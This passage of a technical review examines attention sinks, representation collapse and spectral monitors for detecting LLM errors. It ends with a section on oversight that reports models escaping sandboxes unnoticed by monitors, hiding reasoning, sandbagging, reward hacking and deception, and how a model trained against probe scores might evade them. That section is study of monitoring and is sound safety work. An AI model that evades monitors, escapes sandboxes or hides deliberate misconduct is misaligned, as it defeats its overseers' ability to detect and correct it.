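With every coordinate at zero, the first token has a key of zero, so no query can match it, and heads that would have idled probably spread their attention over ordinary tokens. The multiple-choice scores fell almost to the level of guessing, but school maths was unaffected, possibly because the researchers limited maths answers to 128 tokens. Fu and colleagues' version of Qwen3-4B scored 92% on the same test, so the limit probably cut off many solutions, and the 20% score may reflect answer length more than reasoning. On harder competition problems, full masking lowered the score from 5.9% to 3.3%.

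Full masking even raised the score on XSTest from 66% to 80%. XSTest includes harmless requests that a cautious model might refuse. A single average score would hide that the same masking ruined one ability and seemed to improve another.

As controls, the study zeroed random coordinates or those with the largest values, and both did substantial harm, while zeroing the chosen coordinates did not. But zeroing the same number of coordinates does not disturb the model equally, because a few coordinates account for most of the length of the first token's vector. The finding that moderately weakening the sink helps also rests on gains of about half a point, and the study did not measure how alike the other tokens became.

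### Two designs against smoothing

Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Spectrum*, did measure the representations. They argue that a model can fail in two ways, by mixing tokens so much that they become alike or by mixing them so little that distant tokens never interact. Their remedy adds a second path beside attention:

$$X_{\text{out}} = X_{\text{in}} + \mathrm{Attn}(X_{\text{in}}) + g_\ell\, B_\ell(X_{\text{in}})$$

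The operator $B_\ell$ applies a moving average over recent tokens twice. With a window of two tokens, this gives the current token a weight of 1/4, the one before it 1/2 and the one before that 1/4. The window doubles with each layer, so early layers mix neighbouring tokens and later layers also mix in much earlier ones. The strength $g_\ell$ depends only on the window and the length of the text. Although the new path is meant to counteract smoothing, it also smooths, but without routing everything through a single token.

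On Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuning with the side path gave a higher MMLU score than ordinary fine-tuning (37.8% versus 36.0%) and a higher stable rank of the token representations (1.93 versus 1.36). Stable rank is the total energy divided by the energy in the strongest direction, or $1/q_1$ in the earlier notation, so the strongest direction's share was roughly 52% instead of 74%. A smaller norm for the first token's representation could produce the same change. Average cosine similarity, which is less sensitive to one token with a large norm, was only slightly lower with the side path (0.18 versus 0.22), and neither value is close to collapse.

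A second experiment gives the best evidence for a collapse explanation. Tao and colleagues trained four small models of about 110 million parameters each on 1,000-token texts from NoLiMa, a test in which the question shares no wording with the passage that answers it. They then lengthened the texts. The Differential Transformer subtracts one attention pattern from another to cancel noise.

| Design | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
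|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 99.2% | 80.4% | 23.8% |
| Gated attention | 98.4% | 79.3% | 33.6% |
| Differential Transformer | 100% | 90.2% | 53.9% |
| Ordinary attention with side path | 100% | 98.8% | 83.2% |

As the texts grew longer, the ordinary model's tokens became nearly parallel, while the side-path model's tokens stayed the most distinct. Across designs, a collapse measure correlated with a specific failure to use context. The side path could still help for another reason, since it gives information a fixed route across long distances and adjusts its strength to the length of the text. To separate the two explanations, one could make the side-path model's tokens as similar as the ordinary model's, leave the route open, and see whether accuracy falls.

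The benefit was much smaller in the larger model, Llama-3.2-1B. After fine-tuning on RULER, it scored 60.4% at 32,000 tokens with the side path, compared with 59.6% for the original model. Variants of the side path could have helped test the explanation, but the comparison of them includes only their accuracy, not their stable rank. For example, it shows that fixing the side path's strength cut MMLU to 21.2%, but not how this affected stable rank.

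Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, reduced similarity by a different route. Hopfield networks are an older model of memory, and one version of them has a hidden state that changes gradually. Carried over to a transformer, the hidden state is a running average of attention scores:

$$H_n = \alpha' H_{n-1} + (1-\alpha')\,Q_nK_n^\top$$

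Layer $n$ applies softmax to $H_n$, a weighted sum of its own scores $Q_nK_n^\top$ and those of earlier layers, instead of to its own scores alone. With $\alpha' = 0.5$, the third layer gives its own scores a weight of 1/2, the second layer's 1/4 and the first layer's 1/8. Attention therefore depends less on how similar the tokens have become in the current layer, which weakens the feedback behind doubly exponential collapse.

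In ordinary GPT-2 models, many pairs of tokens had a cosine similarity of almost exactly 1. Adding the hidden state removed that peak and lowered perplexity from 22.9 to 20.7 in the small model. In LLaMA-style models, perplexity fell only slightly on the same text collection, from 14.5 to 14.3. The smallest image model got worse on CIFAR-100. The two parts of the design were tested separately on that model, so those tests provide little evidence about why larger ones improved. Without skip connections, four-layer networks trained well with the hidden state, but at 12 layers both versions did no better than guessing. Perplexity is too general a measure to show which errors, if any, became rarer.

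### Heads that make smoothing easier

Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, found that making tokens more alike improved transformers, which suggests that lower similarity is not good in itself. A Laplacian head replaces the attention matrix $P$ with $I-P$, so each token receives the difference between itself and its attention average, rather than the average that an ordinary head would give it.

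The two earlier tokens have values 2 and 0 and averages 1.5 and 0.5, so subtracting the averages from the values gives 0.5 and −0.5. If the value weight is −1, the skip connection adds −0.5 and 0.5, and the tokens become 1.5 and 0.5. They are closer together, but their mean is still 1. If the value weight is 1, they move apart to 2.5 and −0.5. A Laplacian head can therefore directly make tokens more or less alike, depending on the value weight learned in training.

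Image classifiers learned to smooth, making patches of the same image more alike with depth. Their accuracy on ImageNet rose from 81.5% to 82.7% when three of the twelve heads in each layer were Laplacian. Zhang and Papyan also trained language models with 135 million to 1.45 billion parameters. The largest model's prediction error fell by about 0.9% when every head was Laplacian. These gains held on average over several training runs, and Laplacian heads add no parameters.

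In language models, Zhang and Papyan found that the differences between tokens used fewer directions. This is "smoothing" only in a qualified sense, because they subtracted the mean token before measuring the spectrum and so did not show that the tokens became more alike. Tokens followed by the same next word also formed tighter groups, which resembles the earlier graph example in which each class collapses to its own point.

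The right amount of smoothing seems to depend on the task. In a separate set of image models, making three of the six heads Laplacian improved both classification and segmentation, which requires the model to tell neighbouring parts of an image apart. Making all six heads Laplacian improved classification from 72.1% to 72.9% but did not improve segmentation.

### Why the results remain ambiguous

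The table shows which outcomes each study reports separately. A dash means that the main results don't cover it.

| Change | Similarity or spectrum of tokens | Context use | Reasoning | Confabulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on each head | – | Better after YaRN | School maths up 2.4 points | – |
| Even use of heads (LLaMA3.1-8B) | – | Up 3.5 points | Up 2.5 points | – |
| 10% of first token zeroed | – | – | School maths up 1.7 points | – |
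| Side path | Less collapsed | Better on NoLiMa | – | – |
| Hopfield-style hidden state | Less alike | – | – | – |
| Laplacian heads | Fewer directions | – | – | – |

The last column is empty, so these experiments provide no evidence that smoothing or sinks cause made-up answers. Only the side-path study both changed a collapse measure and scored one of our three failures separately.

Most of the designs also require new training, which can change every weight in the model. A model that trains more smoothly may learn more facts and make up fewer answers, whether or not its tokens are more distinct. The gate, for example, affected non-linearity, the sparsity of head outputs, massive activations and training stability as well as the sink. Its effect also depends on how it is added to the model. When Tao and colleagues added one to a finished Llama-3.2-1B and fine-tuned on a small dataset, MMLU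 fell to 23.2%, slightly worse than guessing.

### An experiment that could decide the question

A decisive test would keep the weights of one open model fixed and change only the similarity of its tokens while it runs. At a chosen layer, we could replace each ordinary token with

$$x_i' = m_i + s\,(x_i - m_i)$$

and then restore its original length. Here $m_i$ is the mean of the ordinary tokens up to position $i$, so that no information leaks back from later ones. We would leave out sinks and tokens with massive activations. Values of $s$ below 1 push tokens together and values above 1 pull them apart. If the tokens have equal length, share a common part and are otherwise perpendicular, a cosine similarity of $\rho$ becomes approximately

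$$\rho' = \frac{\rho}{\rho + s^2(1-\rho)}$$

If the similarity starts at 0.40, setting $s = 0.8$ raises it to 0.51 and setting $s = 1.25$ lowers it to 0.30. Later layers may undo the change, so we would have to measure similarity again in each of them. Scaling attention scores or blending attention with a uniform pattern would also change smoothing but would dilute attention to the needed passage, so any new errors could be due to dispersion.

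One control applies the same small rotation to all the edited tokens, which moves them but leaves the similarities between them unchanged. We could choose the angle so that the tokens move as far as they do under smoothing. Because a rotation may do more general damage than smoothing, a second control should use an angle that raises the model's loss on ordinary text as much as smoothing does.

Each failure needs its own score:

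- **Confabulation:** questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, with refusals counted separately from false answers.
- **Context use:** documents of equal length, like the contract with the 45-day notice period, in which the model's usual guess would be wrong.
- **Brittle reasoning:** pairs of equivalent problems, like the train problem with and without the colour of the carriages, scored by how often the answer changes.

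Pulling token representations apart is more informative than pushing them together. If pushing them together causes errors, that shows only that severe smoothing can break a model, which is not in dispute. If pulling them apart corrects errors that the model normally makes, and the controls do not, then the model's usual level of smoothing contributes to those errors. The effect may be small, and detecting a fall in the failure rate from 30% to 27% takes about 3,500 questions per condition if each condition has its own questions, and usually fewer if all conditions share the same ones.

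The same plan works for sinks. Subtracting a constant from the sink's attention score weakens the sink gradually without removing the token. The steps should be small, because lowering the score by 1 reduces a sink's weight from 0.90 to 0.77 and more than doubles the attention to all other tokens.

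## How to build and judge a spectral monitor

A spectral monitor calculates one or more of the measures from earlier sections while a model runs. When the result crosses a threshold, the system can, for example, send the answer to a person for review or look up the fact. A monitor can be useful even if collapse causes no errors, as long as it predicts errors better than methods that need less computation. It must therefore pass the second and third of our four tests but need not pass the fourth.

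### Name the failure

"Hallucination" is too broad a target for a monitor because it covers failures that need different labels. Someone has to check answers to the question about the translator against outside facts, and answers about the notice period against the contract. *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* has a narrower target, the calls that an AI agent makes to other software. Its monitor is meant to stop calls with invented function names or wrong parameters before they run.

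The type of failure being monitored also limits the choice of signal. The lookback ratio makes sense only when the prompt contains the answer, and HFER has its best results on formal proofs. Labelled data, not the theory of collapse, should determine whether high or low values trigger the alarm. *Spectral Guardrails* associates bad tool calls with lower smoothness and higher spectral entropy, as if the tokens had become less alike, so an alarm for unusually smooth representations would tend to flag the good calls.

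### Secure access and work out the cost

Some signals need attention weights, which most systems never store because fast attention programs process the attention matrix in small blocks and discard each block after use. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, storing every weight at two bytes would take about 80 megabytes for a 200-token text and about 2 terabytes for a 32,000-token text. Binkowski and colleagues note that an efficient version of SinkProbe, their detector based on attention sinks, would need its own attention program to avoid storing all these weights.

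The calculation can also be expensive. The table shows how the work grows with the number of tokens, $N$.

| Signal | What the monitor has to calculate | Work grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on one layer | One weighted sum per token | $N$ |
| AttentionScore | Each token's attention to itself | $N$ |
| Sink scores, causal Laplacian eigenvalues | Average attention each token receives | $N^2$ |
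| Fiedler value, smoothness | One extreme eigenvalue, plus a sum over pairs of tokens for smoothness | $N^2$ |
| HFER, spectral entropy | Half or all of the eigenvectors | $N^3$ |

AttentionScore takes little compute because a fast attention program already calculates the softmax denominator. Each token's attention to itself then needs only one more score per head. Sink scores need every attention weight, but the monitor can sum the weights block by block without storing them. The monitor may not need every head. When Binkowski and colleagues trained their classifier to use as few features as possible, it kept between 1% and 4% of them. For Llama-3.2-3B on school maths, it kept 38 of 6,720.

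The time needed for a full eigendecomposition grows with the cube of the text's length, so doubling the text multiplies the time by eight. Noël proposes the Lanczos method, which iteratively finds $k$ eigenvalues and their eigenvectors in time proportional to $kN^2$. Noël concludes that this allows real-time use on 32,000 tokens, but writes in the limitations section that it may need further engineering. The second statement is safer because Lanczos is much faster only when $k$ is small, as for the Fiedler value. HFER measures the energy in half of all the patterns, so $k = N/2$ and the time is cubic again.

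*Spectral Guardrails* mentions polynomial approximations, which could estimate HFER without computing each eigenvector. For tool calls of under 200 tokens, it gives an added delay of 10 to 50 milliseconds, which most applications could tolerate.

A spectrum that takes more compute does not necessarily predict errors better. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (2026) uses a matrix whose eigenvalues are not its diagonal entries, and keeps only the 16 largest for each selected head to save time. These often matched or beat the same number of Laplacian eigenvalues, but a larger set of Laplacian eigenvalues, which take less compute, could match or beat them.

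Only a closed model's developer can use any of these signals, because outsiders see text and at most some token probabilities. An outsider can still run the closed model's answer through an open model and monitor that model instead. This requires an extra pass through the open model and relies only on information in the text.

### Calibrate on the model in use

The threshold and the best measure don't transfer reliably between models, so each model needs its own labelled examples. In a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks, the effect size for proofs fell from about 3.0 to about 1.6, and spectral entropy became the best measure.

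Noël's estimate of 50 examples is reasonable for setting a threshold once we know which measure and layer to use, but choosing the measure and layer from the same 50 examples is risky. Noël considered 160 combinations of measure and layer for Llama-3.1-8B. If we tried 160 independent, uninformative measures on 25 true and 25 false answers, the best would typically have an apparent AUROC of about 0.73. Real measures are correlated, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The final test therefore needs answers that weren't used to choose the measure and layer.

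Fifty examples also give only a rough estimate of how many errors the monitor will catch. If its true catch rate is 70% of false answers, a test on 25 of them could easily show a rate anywhere from 52% to 88%. And if only 5% of answers are false, someone has to check about 500 answers to find those 25.

Labelling errors matter more when failures are rare. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4 Sonnet check names, dates and citations by searching the web. In a test with planted errors, it found 80.6% of them and wrongly labelled 15.8% of the unchanged items false. Those rates are tolerable where fabrication is common, but if only 5% of items were false, about four fifths of the items labelled false would be true.

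### Compare with simpler and supervised detectors

We should compare the monitor with answer length and token probability on the same answers. Effective rank was barely better than a token count at detecting made-up answers, so this comparison can show early on that a project isn't worth continuing. A spectral measure that predicts worse on its own may still add information. To check, we can train one classifier on length and probability and another on those plus the spectral measure, then compare them on new answers.

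A harder competitor is a supervised probe, a small classifier trained on token representations with labelled examples. Obeso and colleagues gave every token a probability of belonging to a fabricated name, date or citation:

$$p_i = \sigma(w^\top h_i + b)$$

Here $h_i$ is the representation of token $i$ at a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and training sets the vector $w$ and the number $b$. In Llama-3.1-8B, evaluating the formula takes about 4,000 multiplications per token, compared with about 8 billion for the model itself. The result is available as soon as the model produces the token.

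They also trained a version with LoRA adapters, small additions to the model's weights. The adapters improve detection but can change what the model writes, so training penalized such changes. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B. Semantic entropy samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

| Test | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
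| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Medical answers | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia questions | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths problems | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The probes were trained without medical or maths examples, so these are good results. Length could still help the probes a little, because the score for a name or date is the highest score of any token in it, and longer ones have more chances to score high. The main comparison does not include a length baseline.

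Noël compared HFER with probes directly, using proofs and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Detector | Labelled examples | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe from Obeso and colleagues | Millions | 0.981 |
| Noël's own linear probe | 363 | 0.949 |
| HFER, calibrated | 50 | 0.962 |
| HFER, no calibration | 0 | 0.923 |

This comparison is the best argument for a spectral monitor, which did almost as well with far fewer labels. But moving a threshold cannot change AUROC, so the gain from 0.923 to 0.962 must have come from something else, such as a better choice of layer. The labels also included corrections that the spectral detector had prompted. The comparison used formal proofs, where HFER is strongest, and there is no equally direct comparison for made-up answers.

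### Test on new tasks, lengths and versions

Neither kind of detector has been shown to transfer reliably. Lookback Lens, a supervised detector that uses attention, did much worse when moved between summarization and question answering. SinkProbe's main results come from training and testing on the same dataset, so they do not show how well it would transfer.

Measures that need no training can fail on new data as well. EigenScore samples several answers to a question and uses eigenvalues to measure how much their representations vary. *The Illusion of Progress* reports an average AUROC of 0.69 for EigenScore on Llama-3.1-8B, with a language model judging the answers. On a newer multilingual test, Mitsuzawa and Garreau found 0.55 or 0.33 for the same model, depending on how they summarised the token representations. Across three models, EigenScore's AUROC ranged from 0.33 to 0.58, and no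 detector they tried was best on all three.

In Obeso and colleagues' experiments, supervised probes transferred better between models than from short answers to long ones. A probe trained on one model usually lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC when tested on another model's answers. Probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because a small model lacks the information needed to detect a large model's mistakes. Probes trained on long answers did almost as well on short answers as probes trained on short ones, but probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones.

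Prompt length caused a similar problem for the probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which were built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Probes trained on short prompts did not generalise to long ones, and training on long prompts raised the cost more than tenfold. Many spectral measures also change with prompt length, so they need separate thresholds for different length ranges. These thresholds need rechecking whenever the model changes.

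### Set a threshold and an action

Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.80 and catches 70% of false answers while flagging 25% of true ones. It sees 10,000 answers, of which 500 are false. It flags 350 of the false answers and 2,375 of the 9,500 true ones, so only 13% of its flags are right. In general, if a share $\pi$ of answers is false, the detector catches a share $r$ of those, and it flags a share $f$ of the true answers, then the share of correct flags (precision) is

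$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

AUROC does not depend on $\pi$, so a detector can score well in a test but perform poorly in use. The table shows results for the same detector on other collections of 10,000 answers.

| False answers | False answers flagged | True answers flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,500 | 1,250 | 74% |
| 2,000 | 1,400 | 2,000 | 41% |
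| 500 | 350 | 2,375 | 13% |
| 10 | 7 | about 2,500 | 0.3% |

A stricter threshold makes a larger share of the flags correct, but it also misses more false answers. If the scores of true and false answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags just 2% of the true answers would catch only about 19% of the false ones. With 500 false answers, about a third of the flags would then be right.

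In *Spectral Guardrails*, smoothness at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B separated bad tool calls from good ones little better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.541. The paper still calls it a near-perfect detector, because a single threshold caught 213 of the 217 bad calls. That threshold also flagged nearly 690 of the 783 good calls, so precision was only 23.6%. Flagging all 1,000 calls would have caught every bad one with a precision of 21.7%.

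Another result in the paper looks much better, but it comes from financial calls, 61.3% of which were bad. The monitor caught 86.1% of the bad calls at a precision of 81.0%, which implies that it also flagged about 32% of the good ones. At the same rates, its precision would be about 12% if only 5% of calls were bad. The paper's best combination of measures is more convincing, with an AUROC of 0.900 on Mistral-7B, where about a fifth of the calls were bad.

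What is done with a flagged answer should depend on the monitor's precision. In the example with 500 false answers, withholding every flagged answer would suppress almost seven true answers for each false one. When Obeso and colleagues made a model decline to answer whenever a probe's score rose too high, the model made up substantially fewer answers but lost about half of its correct ones. They consider their probes too unreliable for production use, even though the best ones caught about 70% of fabricated items at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

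Looking up the flagged answers makes more sense. If each lookup corrected any error it found, checking the 2,725 flagged answers would lower the error rate from 5% to 1.5%. Checking the same number of answers at random would catch about 136 errors instead of 350. The lookups are worthwhile if preventing one false answer is worth at least eight lookups.

Ranking several attempts at the same problem requires no threshold. The system only has to choose the best attempt, as in Noël's test with 16 proofs, and a wrong choice may be no worse than a random one.

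Spectral measures could also show that a new version of a model works differently from the last one. Scores on individual prompts may overlap heavily between versions, but averages over thousands of prompts can reveal a small shift. *Spectral Archaeology* (Noël, 2026) compared active and passive sentences in ten languages, using 200 pairs per language. In Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, rewriting English sentences in the passive cut the Fiedler value at the second layer from about 0.90 to 0.14. The value barely changed in the other nine languages. Phi-3.5-mini showed the same drop, but Phi-2 and Phi-4 did not.

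Such a shift is a reason to run more tests, but it doesn't show that the model has become worse. Noël restored 36% of Phi-3-mini's lost connectivity by adding a vector to its representations, and perplexity improved by 9.5%. The same method improved Llama-3B's perplexity by 26.8% while restoring almost no connectivity, so better predictions evidently did not depend on a higher Fiedler value. A version check should therefore use the same prompts for both versions and rerun the ordinary accuracy tests when the averages change.

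### Mistakes and deliberate misconduct

Interest in internal signals has grown because the usual way of overseeing AI agents is becoming less reliable. Developers commonly have one model read another's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before acting. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

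A Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for previously tested models was about 6 minutes. In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused.

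Written reasoning may become even less informative. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that better pretraining improves a model's ability to reason without writing, and that reinforcement learning can give the model more control over what it writes. They expect written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. Representations and attention weights exist whether or not a model writes anything down, so they are an obvious thing to monitor.

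Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight* and concluded that methods based on internal signals are a promising backstop but still too immature to make up for oversight lost elsewhere. The exception is simple linear probes, which developers have begun to use in production.

Spectral monitors are further behind, because the evidence for them concerns mistakes. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) distinguishes mistakes from unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. No published study seems to have tested a spectral measure on either of the last two. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) studies a related problem, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. But it intervenes on networks of attention heads to bring out the hidden ability, rather than detecting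 that a model is hiding it.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained supervised linear probes to recognise deceptive arguments for wrong answers to factual questions. Accuracy was no better than chance in models with 1.5 billion parameters, 70% to 80% in models with more than 7 billion, and above 90% in versions trained to reason.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that models show a clear internal signal when they cheat to earn a reward, and that probes can detect it in real time. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports effective probes for sabotage and for deception that the model does not mention in its text. Google's probes and *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) address a different problem, misuse by people.

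Success at detecting mistakes is little evidence that a spectral monitor can detect lies. HFER may partly reflect how predictable a text is to the model, and a planned lie can be as predictable as the truth. To test whether a monitor detects lies, researchers could collect true answers, honest mistakes and deliberate falsehoods of similar length from one model. They couldn't include an instruction to lie in only one condition, because the extra instruction would itself change the attention pattern. If the monitor separates lies from true answers but not from honest mistakes, it has detected only that the answer is wrong.

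A model that tries to evade monitoring poses a harder problem. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* leaves open how well its probes would work against such a model, particularly if developers used the scores in training. A model rewarded for low scores, whether from a probe or a spectral measure, might learn to keep them low while still misbehaving. Misconduct is also likely to be rare. With 10 bad actions among 10,000, the detector in our example would flag about 2,500 harmless actions to catch seven bad ones. It could help people decide which records to read first, but it could not show that the unflagged actions were safe.
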